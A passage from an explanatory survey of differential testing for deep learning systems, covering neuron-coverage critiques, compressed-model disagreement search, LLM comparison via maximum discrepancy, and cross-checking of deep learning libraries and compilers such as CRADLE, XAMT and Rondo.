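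DeepXplore depends on its constraints to keep the right answer unchanged. For example, a slightly darker photograph of a car still shows a car. Csmith's rules against undefined behaviour serve the same purpose for C programs, but they follow from a written standard, while DeepXplore's constraints rest on a judgment about images. Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined images from DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest. Many road scenes had become completely white but kept their original labels. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a white image, so a disagreement between models about one is a false alarm.

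If the altered image should get the same answer as the seed, a tester doesn't need a second network. DLFuzz, a later tool, compares a single network's answers before and after the change, which is a form of metamorphic testing. On the digit and photograph networks that DeepXplore had used, DLFuzz produced about 2.4 to 6.8 times as many adversarial inputs as DeepXplore, with much smaller changes to the images.

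If the other networks all still classify the altered image as a car, it probably still shows one. Pei and colleagues rely on this when they use the majority answer as a label, and the retraining result suggests that these labels were usually right for digits. But networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and retraining on the majority label then trains the one correct network to make it too.

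### The dispute over neuron coverage

A neuron coverage figure means little without its activation threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured sets of 100 unaltered images on eight networks and found average coverage of 86 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. Counts of the neurons themselves also vary. Pei and colleagues give 1,560 for a driving network in which Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669, probably because such networks apply one filter at many positions in the image, and a tester can count it once or once per position. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and adds that failures remain to be found after coverage reaches 100 per cent.

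Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether higher coverage makes better tests. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial images and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with different amounts of coverage, and checked how coverage related to three qualities: the share of images that fooled the network, how natural the images looked by two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For each quality they calculated 64 correlations, using different networks, methods and thresholds, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

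| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage can distort a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each handwritten digit, all correctly classified, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the images as an 8. Images of 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so turning other digits into 8s is an easy way to raise coverage.

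DeepXplore's own results are less favourable to coverage than they first appear. In three runs on digits, Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the coverage goal. Including the goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent and increased the average distance between the altered images and their seeds by 7 to 30 per cent. They interpret the greater distance as greater diversity, and argue that many of the lost disagreements would have been repeats of the same fault. But the distance only adds up how much each pixel changed, so badly damaging an image also increases it. The results on naturalness suggest that some of the extra distance was damage.

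The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues also has a weakness, because their added term competes with the goal of fooling the network. The average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its highest weight, so some of the negative correlations may reflect this competition rather than an effect of coverage. The researchers warn against making coverage the objective of a search, but do not call it useless.

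Other studies also question whether coverage is a useful guide for testing neural networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial examples, not from high coverage. For *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on tests from a coverage-guided tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the quality of these models did not rise with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a standard adversarial method.

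By 2020, researchers had proposed finer measures than neuron coverage. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others check for neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, or measure how unusual a network's internal activity is. Tests guided by some of these measures have found more faults. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that searching for extreme neuron outputs exposed four times as many defects in a compressed version of one image network as an earlier tool, TensorFuzz, did.

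A 2023 measure called Neural Coverage dropped thresholds and used the spread of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers avoided this by counting only tests that raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. For these four tests, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order lowered the value by up to 10.42 per cent.

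Kim and colleagues also object to judging a coverage measure by how many faults the covered tests reveal, because a test set made up entirely of adversarial images may expose many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This objection also applies to the first row of the table above. It does not make neuron coverage a better guide for finding disagreements, since the aim of that task is to expose faults.

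### A model and its compressed copy

Developers often compress a network before putting it on a phone. One common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The compressed copy should give the same answers as the original, so the original serves as the specification for this comparison, and a tester does not need to know what an image really shows. The two models rarely disagree, which makes inputs that expose a difference hard to find.

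Suppose a model outputs "yes" when 0.337x is greater than 1, and its compressed copy rounds the weight to 0.34. The original's output changes at x = 2.967 and the copy's at x = 2.941, so they disagree only between these two points. A random x between 0 and 10 falls there about once in 380 attempts. A tester finds disagreements faster by searching for inputs close to where the original's output changes.

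*DiffChaser* (2019), by Xie, Ma and colleagues, searches for images on which models disagree. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of a seed image and measures the gap between each copy's two highest class scores. It then selects images with small gaps, mixes their pixels, changes a few pixels at random and repeats. As the gap shrinks, the images approach the boundary between two classes, where the models are most likely to differ. The search uses the scores but no gradients, and a limit on how far any pixel may change keeps the images close to the seed.

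The following table shows how many of 100 seeds led each tool to a disagreement within two minutes. The compressed copies stored either 1 per cent or all of the weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

| Network and share of weights rounded | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, 1 per cent | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| LeNet-1, all | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| LeNet-5, 1 per cent | 95 | 6 | 0 |
| LeNet-5, all | 100 | 4 | 2 |
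| ResNet-20, 1 per cent | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet-20, all | 100 | 21 | 40 |

DeepXplore searches for inputs that change one model's answer while keeping the other model's confidence high. This is hard when the two models are nearly identical, because almost any change to the input affects both alike. DiffChaser instead allows confidence to fall in both models.

Xie, Ma and colleagues also converted models for phones without compressing them, which should have left their behaviour unchanged. DiffChaser still found disagreements for 4 to 18 per cent of seeds with TensorFlow Lite and 85 to 100 per cent with Apple's CoreML. The researchers suggest that differences in numerical precision or software may have caused the disagreements.

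Later tools made the search more efficient. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes DFLARE, which succeeded on every seed for thirteen compressed networks, while DiffChaser succeeded on 86.3 per cent of seeds. On one of these networks, with 500 seeds, DFLARE took 8.9 minutes and DiffChaser took 6.1 hours. *DiverGet* (2022) reports more disagreements than DiffChaser, but the tool that found its first disagreement sooner varied by network.

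### Changing a sentence one word at a time

A search over text cannot make changes as small as brightening a pixel by 1 per cent, because words are discrete. Readers also notice any change of wording, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Trying every possible sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 29,157 words allows about 5 × 10³⁵ sequences of eight words.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for sentences on which language models disagree by changing one word at a time. They compared nine models, from simple tables of word sequences to GPT-2, by checking which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability. In a controversial sentence pair, two models assign much higher probabilities to different sentences. People then judge which sentence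 they would be more likely to encounter.

To build such a pair, the method starts with a natural sentence n and looks for a new sentence s that solves this problem:

minimise log p(s | model 1), subject to log p(s | model 2) ≥ log p(n | model 2).

The goal is to turn a sentence n into a sentence s that is as improbable as possible for model 1 but no less probable than n for model 2. The search picks one of the eight word positions, looks for the replacement that most lowers the probability for model 1 while meeting the condition for model 2, and moves to another position. It stops when eight positions in a row yield no improvement. A second search with the models' roles reversed gives the other half of the pair. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", one search reached "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is much less probable for GPT-2 but no less probable for another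 model, ELECTRA.

The amount of computation needed depends on the model. For the simplest ones, the group could calculate the probability of all 29,157 replacements. For GPT-2, they tried only words that the model considered reasonably likely at that position. Four other models were so slow that the group had to estimate which replacements were worth testing. A word-by-word search can get stuck when no single replacement helps, even if changing two words together would. The group therefore ran 100 searches for each of the 36 pairs of models and used the ten best results.

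One hundred people judged the sentences. Golan and colleagues found no significant differences between the nine models on random pairs of natural sentences, because the models mostly gave the same sentence the higher probability. Controversial pairs separated the models clearly. GPT-2 matched human choices best, while the three weakest models did worse than guessing on pairs built to expose their errors. The method also revealed faults in the strong models. For each of the nine models, it produced altered sentences that the model rated at least as probable as the originals, but people usually preferred the originals.

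People settle these disagreements, but they do not always agree themselves. At least nine of the ten people who saw a pair made the same choice for 52.2 per cent of the random natural pairs but only 36.6 per cent of the controversial natural pairs, so the search had selected sentences that are harder for people too. The figure was 60 per cent for the artificial pairs, possibly because one of the two sentences was often nonsense.

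### Choosing prompts from a large pool

A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words, so testing thousands of possible replacements for each word of a prompt would take a great deal of computation. A tester can instead collect many prompts in advance and pick those on which two models' answers differ most. This approach, called maximum discrepancy competition, comes from research on models that rate image quality. People need to judge only the selected prompts, which are the most likely to show that one of the models is wrong.

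Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, applied it to eight language models and cite both McKeeman and DeepXplore as inspiration. They prepared 30,000 prompts for each of four skills: scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For each pair of models i and j, they repeatedly chose the prompt x with the lowest value of

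M(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)) + λM(x, I).

Here M measures how similar two texts are in meaning, fᵢ(x) is model i's answer, and I is the set of prompts already chosen. The term weighted by λ discourages near-repeats. Without it, four of the ten writing prompts chosen for one comparison were about poetry.

With ten prompts for each of the 28 pairs of models, people had to make 280 comparisons per skill. The method reduces only human work, since the eight models still had to write 240,000 answers per skill. The group compared the resulting mathematics ranking for seven of the models with their ranking by accuracy on a standard set of school problems. The two rankings differed only in the order of the last two models. When the ten prompts per pair were chosen at random instead, the second-best model ranked fifth.

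A low similarity score does not mean that either answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues distinguish ties in which both answers are good in different ways from ties in which both are bad in different ways. Most of the chosen writing prompts were open-ended, such as requests for a short story, and had many acceptable answers. The measure can also miss important differences, such as when two solutions to a mathematics problem have almost identical wording but reach different numbers.

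*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extends the approach to reward models, which score answers to guide the training of language models. Disagreement is easier to define for reward models than for chatbots, because two reward models disagree whenever one scores answer A higher and the other scores answer B higher, however the answers are worded. A person still has to decide which answer is better. Other methods describe in words how two models' answers differ.

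### How often users would meet a disagreement

In the mathematics comparison by Feng and colleagues, the highest and lowest ratings were 355 points apart with the chosen prompts and 81 points apart with random ones. On the usual rating scale, a 355-point lead means winning about 88 per cent of comparisons, and an 81-point lead about 61 per cent. The chosen prompts made the order of the models clearer by exaggerating the differences between them. Similarly, the weak language models that did worse than guessing on controversial sentences were about as good as GPT-2 at predicting people's choices on ordinary ones.

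The number of disagreements a search finds does not indicate how common they are. Suppose that, in a pool of 30,000 prompts, one pair of models gives importantly different answers to about 300 (1 per cent) and another pair to about 9,000 (30 per cent). If a tester picks the ten prompts with the largest differences for each pair, both pairs will probably differ importantly on all ten. Weighting the chosen prompts differently cannot recover the true rates, because the selection rule leaves out nearly all of the pool.

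DiffChaser's success rate of 100 per cent means that its search found a disagreement near every seed. The compressed model may still give the same answer as the original on most images, and a phone's camera may never produce the particular noise that the search constructed.

To estimate how often users would notice a difference between two models, a tester needs a random sample of the inputs users send. If the models disagree on 10 of 1,000 such prompts, the true rate is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. But a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a disagreement that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, while a directed search might find it quickly.

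## Cross-checking deep learning libraries and compilers, 2019 to 2026

DeepXplore's networks could disagree because they had learned different things. Testers can also run a single trained network on different backends, meaning the libraries, compilers or hardware that carry out its computations. Because its weights are fixed, the network is a definite mathematical function, and every backend should give the same result for the same input. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog on one backend, it should make the same mistake on the others. The compared systems therefore share a specification again, as C compilers do.

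Programmers usually build networks with a deep learning library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. The library provides functions that work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A mistake in one of these functions can affect every model that uses it.

### Why correct libraries give different sums

Csmith's programs used whole numbers, so correct compilers had to produce exactly the same checksum. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The common float32 format has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that.

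Suppose two programs add 16,777,216, 1 and 1 in float32. The first adds from left to right and returns 16,777,216, because float32 cannot represent 16,777,217 and each addition rounds back to 16,777,216. The second adds the two 1s first and returns 16,777,218. Both programs are correct, because each follows the rounding rules at every step.

Libraries and compilers often rearrange sums to make them faster, which changes the rounding. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several optimisations that do this, such as merging operations or processing several numbers at once. Requiring exactly equal outputs would therefore flag almost every test of a neural network.

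Testers instead accept differences within a tolerance, but a good tolerance is hard to choose. The two totals above differ by 2, so a fixed tolerance of 0.001 would raise a false alarm over a difference of about one part in eight million. A relative tolerance, set as a fraction of the value, would allow that difference. But if each program then subtracts 16,777,216, the results are 0 and 2, which no reasonable relative tolerance would allow. The fixed tolerance can also miss real faults, such as a library returning 0 when the correct answer is a probability of 0.0005.

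A small difference in a classifier's output usually matters only if it changes the answer. A fall of 15 percentage points in confidence will rarely change the answer of a digit-recognition model whose average confidence is 95 per cent, but it might change the move chosen by a Go-playing model whose average confidence is 60 per cent. When two options have nearly equal scores, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses.

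### One model on three backends

In *CRADLE* (2019), Pham, Lutellier and colleagues compared three backends of Keras, a library that lets programmers run the same model on TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano. They ran 30 trained models on 11 data sets with 15 versions of Keras. CNTK and Theano always gave slightly different numbers, even without any bug. They did not test training, because it usually involves random choices.

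CRADLE decides which differences matter by using the correct answers that come with the data sets. For a classifier, it gives each backend a score based on the rank r of the correct label among the model's answers:

σ = 2⁵⁻ʳ if r is at most 5, and σ = 0 otherwise.

The distance between two backends is |σ₁ − σ₂|, where σ₁ and σ₂ are their scores. In one test, the correct label for a photograph was "petri dish". The model ranked it first on TensorFlow, which scored 16, and outside the top five on CNTK, which scored 0. The distance was therefore 16. If the model had ranked it third on CNTK, that score would have been 4 and the distance 12.

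Some models output numbers instead of classes, such as the steering angle for a car. If Y is one backend's output, Y′ is the other's and O is the recorded answer, each with N numbers, CRADLE calculates

δ(Y) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Yᵢ − Oᵢ|

D = |δ(Y) − δ(Y′)| / (δ(Y) + δ(Y′)).

If the recorded angle is 0 and the backends return 0.4 and −0.1, their errors are 0.4 and 0.1, and D is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The labels only measure the size of a difference and are not used to decide which backend is at fault. In one test, the model classified a picture of bananas correctly on a faulty TensorFlow backend, but as a tennis ball on CNTK, which ran the model correctly. The mistake was in the model, and the TensorFlow fault happened to cancel it.

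Both distances can miss real differences. Steering angles of 0.4 and −0.4 have the same error if the recorded angle is 0, so D is 0 even though the car would turn in opposite directions. For classification, the distance is also 0 if the correct label is outside the top five on both backends, even when their first choices differ.

Pham and colleagues called two backends inconsistent for a model if at least one input gave a distance of 8 or more for a classifier, or 0.2 or more by the second measure. The classifier distance reaches 8 when one backend ranks the correct label first and the other does not, or when one ranks it second and the other ranks it outside the top five.

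Comparing only the model's accuracy on each backend would have missed some of these cases. One model for recognising dog breeds had the same accuracy, 29.9 per cent, on TensorFlow and CNTK, although a bug in CNTK's backend changed some of its predictions.

### Finding the layer where the outputs diverge

The petri dish error came from batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the values in a network to a standard spread. The correct formula divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The CNTK backend divided by √variance + ε instead. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.001, the two divisors are about 1.0005 and 1.001, so the mistake hardly matters. If the variance is 0.0001, the divisors are about 0.033 and 0.011, so the faulty result is about three times the correct value. The bug made one model classify 580 of 5,000 photographs inconsistently.

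That model makes 781 calls to backend functions for a single image. To find the faulty one, Pham and colleagues compared the output of every layer on the two backends. Let δ(L) be the average absolute difference between the two outputs of layer L, and let δₚ be the largest such difference among the layers that feed into L. CRADLE calculates how sharply the difference grows at L:

R(L) = (δ(L) − δₚ) / (δₚ + 10⁻⁷).

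Suppose four consecutive layers have differences of 0.000001, 0.000001, 0.2 and 0.3. The fourth layer has the largest difference, but most of it comes from the third, so its R is only 0.5. The third layer has an R of about 180,000, so the search for the bug should start there. CRADLE highlights the quarter of layers with the highest R values.

The tests produced 361 inconsistencies, counting each combination of model, backend pair and Keras version separately. Many repeated the same problem in successive versions. CRADLE counted how many inputs fell into each range of distances and merged the cases with identical counts, which left 104 unique inconsistencies. The researchers sorted these by hand into seven bugs, taking one to two hours per bug. Five crashes brought the total to 12 bugs, three of them previously unknown.

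For four of the seven bugs behind the inconsistencies, the first function CRADLE highlighted was the one the developers had fixed. For a fifth, it highlighted the faulty function later. For the other two, it highlighted only related functions.

### Bugs and legitimate differences

CRADLE could test only the operations that its 30 models used. LEMON, a 2020 tool, altered existing models to get more variety. *CITADEL* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reports that LEMON still reached only 35 of TensorFlow's functions.

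*Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020) altered the settings of a network's layers, its weights and its inputs, and kept the changes that most increased the difference between two libraries' results. In one example, TensorFlow and Theano both recognised a handwritten 2, and their final layers differed by an average of 0.01. Altering the image raised the difference to 0.89, and Theano then classified it as a 4. The altered images did not need to look natural, as DeepXplore's did, because a library should do the arithmetic correctly for any input.

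The group then examined 151 distinct inconsistencies by hand. Bugs had caused 68 of them. The other 83 arose because libraries implemented an operation differently, though neither implementation was wrong. The researchers also checked 20 inconsistencies that Audee had set aside as rounding effects, and rounding had caused all 20.

One legitimate difference involves padding. Image networks often add a border of zeros around an image before processing it. If the total number of extra columns is odd, TensorFlow puts more of them on the right, while Theano always adds the same number on both sides, so the network processes slightly shifted images. Guo and colleagues did not consider this a bug in either library, but Pham and colleagues had counted what appears to be the same difference among CRADLE's bugs. Both verdicts are reasonable because each library may choose its own padding, but Keras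 let users switch backends and expect the same model. The developers of several models had already added workarounds.

CRADLE's method of locating faults always marks a quarter of the layers, even if only one is at fault. Audee instead changes the settings of a suspicious layer one at a time and checks whether the difference disappears, which identifies the setting as well as the layer. Someone must still read the source code to decide whether the cause is a bug.

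### Comparing single functions

Whole networks test a library's thousands of functions only indirectly, so later tools called the functions directly. EAGLE (2022) tests one library at a time by comparing different combinations of operations that should give the same result. For example, summing a whole table should give the same total as summing each row and then adding the row totals, apart from rounding. Zhang and colleagues report that EAGLE used 16 equivalence rules and found 25 inconsistencies and bugs in TensorFlow and PyTorch.

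DeepREL (2022) looks for related functions in the same library, runs them on the same inputs and compares their results, including whether each call succeeds. It tested more than 1,000 PyTorch functions. DeepREL doesn't need a second library, but two functions in one library may rely on the same faulty code.

TensorScope (2023) compared functions across libraries. It matched them by examining converters, programs that translate a model from one library to another. A converter records which function, or sequence of functions, in the second library replaces each function in the first. The matches are reliable but limited to the libraries and functions that the converters cover.

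XAMT, the tool that Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, describe, does without converters. It matches functions in PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, MindSpore, PaddlePaddle and Chainer in three steps:

1. Translate names into common ones, partly with a list of equivalents that the researchers compiled from the libraries' documentation. PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`, which both limit numbers to a range, become `clip`. Do the same for the functions' parameters, so that `dim` and `axis` both become `axis`.
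2. Run each pair of possible matches on the same ordinary input. Keep the pair if both calls succeed and the outputs agree within 0.001.
3. Join matching pairs into groups, and run every function in a group again to check that they all agree, since pairs that match within a tolerance need not form a consistent group.

Of 20,202 pairs, 11,591 passed the second step. XAMT could not construct a common call for 7,163 and rejected the remaining 1,448. The result was 676 groups containing 2,563 functions.

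Requiring agreement at the start could exclude a function that gives wrong answers even on ordinary inputs, so Duan and colleagues examined the 184 rejected pairs whose outputs had differed. They found no bugs among them. The requirement reduced the number of possible faults XAMT flagged for people to check from 194 to 109.

### A score that guides the search

After matching the functions, XAMT looks for inputs on which they differ. It changes an input at random and calculates a disagreement score from the outputs y₁, …, yₙ of the n functions in the group:

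S(x) = [(1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²] / (‖ȳ‖² + mε).

Here ȳ is the average output, m is the number of values in each output, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction is the variance between the functions, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers.

Suppose three functions return 2.0, 2.0 and 2.3. The average is 2.1, the variance is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02, and the score is about 0.02/4.41 = 0.0045. If a change to the input makes the third function return 2.6, the score rises to about 0.0165. XAMT counts a change as progress if it raises the score by at least 0.001. After 20 changes in a row without progress, it starts again from a new input.

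The score only guides the search. XAMT reports a disagreement if one function crashes while another succeeds, if the outputs have different shapes, or if any two finite values differ by more than 0.001. It also reports a disagreement if infinities or NaN values appear in different places in the outputs. NaN, short for "not a number", is the floating-point result of an undefined calculation such as 0 divided by 0.

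XAMT found 72 reproducible discrepancies, four of them crashes. The other 68 all remained at a tolerance of 0.0001, and 60 remained at 0.01. When the search made random changes without a score to guide them, it found only 47 of the 72 cases. This comparison favours the full tool because it counts only cases that the full tool had found.

In one case, TensorFlow returned infinity for the inverse error function, a standard function in statistics, at the largest float32 number below 1. The correct answer is about 3.83. In another, a Keras function that checks whether two numbers are close did not count infinity as close to infinity.

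Duan and colleagues checked each case against the documentation and, where possible, against the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, rather than assuming that the majority was right. They then sent 72 reports to the developers.

| Library at fault | Reports | Confirmed | Pending | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| TensorFlow | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
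| JAX | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| PaddlePaddle | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Chainer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MindSpore | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 25 | 41 | 6 |

Developers had confirmed 25 of the 31 reports that had an outcome, and had fixed 23 of the bugs. Most of the unconfirmed reports were still waiting for a decision, so the overall confirmation rate of 35 per cent is a poor measure of how many discrepancies are real bugs.

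### Why the processor was a poor reference

Many earlier testers compared a library's results on an ordinary processor (CPU) with its results on a graphics processor (GPU), which is easy because nobody has to match functions or translate parameters. Duan and colleagues checked whether this comparison would also have caught the discrepancies XAMT found. They repeated 60 of them with the original inputs, and the libraries' results differed again each time. Fifty of the functions could run on both kinds of processor, and none of the 50 gave different results on the two.

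The choice of reference therefore determines which faults a tester can see. If programmers misunderstand how a function should treat infinity, they are likely to make the same mistake in its CPU and GPU versions, and comparing the two would miss it. Comparing one C compiler with optimisation on and off has the same weakness. A separately written library is less likely to contain the same mistake, but legitimate differences between the libraries cause more false alarms.

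Comparing processors may still be useful. XAMT found all these cases by comparing libraries on CPUs, so it could not have found faults that exist only in GPU code, which a CPU–GPU comparison is good at finding. Different inputs might also have exposed some of the same faults. When Duan and colleagues let two older tools choose their own inputs, FreeFuzz found 2 of the 15 bugs within its scope, and DeepREL found 1 of the 11 within its scope.

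Comparing two libraries can miss bugs in code they share. Keras ran on top of TensorFlow in these tests, and some of its functions used TensorFlow's code, so both libraries could return the same wrong answer.

### Building valid networks for a compiler

A deep learning library normally runs a network one operation at a time. A deep learning compiler first examines the whole network and produces faster code for it, for example by merging several operations into one. The compiler's input is a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each connection carries a tensor from one operation to the next. Testers therefore need many valid graphs, just as McKeeman and the Csmith group needed valid C programs.

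NNSmith (2023) builds a graph one operation at a time and tracks the shape and number type of every tensor. If one operation produces a table with 2 rows and 3 columns, the next can multiply it only by a table with 3 rows. NNSmith includes such rules for each operation and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to choose sizes that fit.

A valid graph can still produce NaN values, for example by taking the logarithm of a negative number. Almost any calculation that uses a NaN gives another NaN, so NaNs from an early operation can spread to the whole output and hide a compiler error in a later operation. NNSmith therefore uses gradients to search for inputs that avoid NaNs. Suppose a graph calculates log(x − 5) and x starts at 3. The gradient of x − 5 shows that raising x will increase the argument, so the search raises x until it is above 5.

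XAMT, by contrast, deliberately inserts infinities and NaN values, because a tester checking a single function also wants to know how it handles them. Of XAMT's 72 discrepancies, 20 required extreme or non-finite inputs.

Valid graphs may leave a compiler's optimisations untested, because an optimisation may apply only to one particular arrangement of operations, which a random graph seldom contains. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 12 hours of NNSmith tests reached only 24.75 per cent of the branches in the optimisation code of TVM, a widely used compiler. Their tool, OATest, takes the necessary arrangements from the compiler developers' tests and inserts them into graphs made by NNSmith. In 12-hour runs, OATest found 42 bugs in TVM and a second compiler, while NNSmith alone found five.

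### The second call returns 9

PyTorch's compiler compiles a model when a program first calls it, then reuses the stored code on later calls if certain conditions, called guards, still hold. For example, a guard may require the input to have the same shape. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 123 bugs in the frontend, the part of the compiler that reads the Python program and creates the guards. They then used a language model to write new tests based on the causes of these bugs. By comparing compiled and uncompiled runs, they found 23 more bugs, 15 of which developers confirmed.

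A missing guard may cause no error until a later call. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two PyTorch functions that have the same code structure, except that one adds its inputs and the other multiplies them. A program calls the addition function with 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. When it then calls the multiplication function with the same numbers, the compiler reuses the stored code for addition, and the program gets 9 again. It would have gotten 18 if it had called only the multiplication function.

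Ge and colleagues call this a stateful bug because it depends on information the compiler keeps from earlier calls. Their tool, Rondo, generates sequences of calls and runs each sequence in three ways.

| Run | First call: add 6 and 3 | Second call: multiply 6 by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without compilation | 9 | 18 |
| Compiled afresh for each call | 9 | 18 |
| Compiled, with stored code kept | 9 | 9 |

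The first two runs agree, so compilation itself works. The third run differs from the second only in keeping the stored code, so reuse is the likely cause. If both compiled runs had returned 9 for the second call, the tester would suspect an ordinary compilation bug.

Rondo must also separate the compiler's stored information from changes the program is supposed to make. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w, which starts at 2. The program calls the model with 3 and gets 6, sets w to 4, and calls the model with 3 again. The answer should now be 12, but a compiler that kept the old weight would return 6. Removing the earlier steps would also remove the change to w, which would make 6 the correct answer. Rondo therefore repeats the earlier steps, clears only the compiler's stored information, and runs the last call again. If the answer changes from 6 to 12, the bug is stateful.

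Rondo cannot try every possible sequence, so it favours those that trigger unusual compiler behaviour. Each compilation event adds 1/(1 + c) to a sequence's score, where c is the number of times that kind of event has occurred before. A new kind of event adds 1, while one that has already occurred nine times adds 0.1.

Rondo's comparison rule is stricter than a single tolerance. Whole numbers must match exactly, a zero never matches a non-zero value, and the tolerance for other numbers depends on their format. Rondo also compares gradients, because a model can return the right output but fail to produce the gradients that training needs.

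### Alarms and shorter call sequences

Rondo found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore. Thirty-five of the bugs were stateful, including 22 in PyTorch. The researchers reported 39 of the 117, and developers confirmed 35 of those reports and fixed 18 bugs.

Ge and colleagues also measured what each part of the comparison contributed, using 50,074 test cases they had labelled. Each row of the table includes the checks in the rows above it.

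| Check added | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 31 | 0 |
| Numbers from the uncompiled run and the run that keeps stored code | 354 | 3 |
| Numbers from the freshly compiled run | 382 | 3 |
| Shapes, number types, special values and program state | 487 | 3 |
| Mathematical and consistency rules | 539 | 4 |

Of Rondo's 543 alarms, 539 were correct, a precision of 99.26 per cent. This is much better than Audee's result, where 83 of 151 inconsistencies were legitimate differences, although the two studies counted different things. Rondo probably does better because it compares runs of the same model within one framework, so design differences between libraries cannot cause a disagreement. The precision does not account for bugs that Rondo missed. The freshly compiled run added only 28 correct alarms, but it also helps show whether stored code caused a failure.

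Rondo then shortens each failing sequence by a form of delta debugging. It accepts a shorter sequence only if the same call fails in the same way and, for a stateful bug, if that call still gives the right answer without the compiler's stored information. It shortened 44 of the 117 sequences, by 83.34 per cent on average, from about 22 calls to fewer than two. Many of the others were already short, since half of the original sequences had three calls or fewer.

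### Faults that leave the output unchanged

A compiler can make a serious mistake without changing the result of a test. In *Finding Compiler-Platform Interaction Bugs in Deep Learning Pipelines via Cross-Layer Constraints*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,022 tests in which GeneSys, a compiler for specialised AI hardware, finished normally and the compiled programs produced outputs. In 691 of them, the compiler had miscalculated how much memory a tensor needed, and the program exceeded its memory without warning. The researchers found these faults by adding checks inside the compiler, such as whether each tensor fits in the device's memory.

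Comparing only outputs also misses slow code. Zhang and colleagues took problems from existing bug reports and checked whether similar functions had them too. One PyTorch function should have run faster when it split its work into groups, taking at most about 20 seconds, but it took 46.75 seconds. Their tool found 13 such performance bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### How often compilation changes a prediction

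Developers who test a model before compiling it need to know how far their results apply to the compiled version. Li and colleagues estimate how often the original and compiled models predict different labels when a given input is changed slightly at random. Their method samples changed inputs until it has enough evidence to decide whether the rate of disagreement is below a chosen limit, or until it reaches a maximum number of samples.

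The researchers made 840 such checks with two compilers, PyTorch's TorchInductor and NVIDIA's TensorRT. In 817 checks, they concluded that at most one prediction in 1,000 changed. The rate was higher in four, and the evidence was insufficient in 19. Each result applies only to random changes around one input, and users may send quite different inputs. A rate above one in 1,000 does not prove that the compiler has a bug, because rounding alone can change a prediction when two labels have almost equal scores.

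## Comparing a model with its replacement, 2016 to 2026

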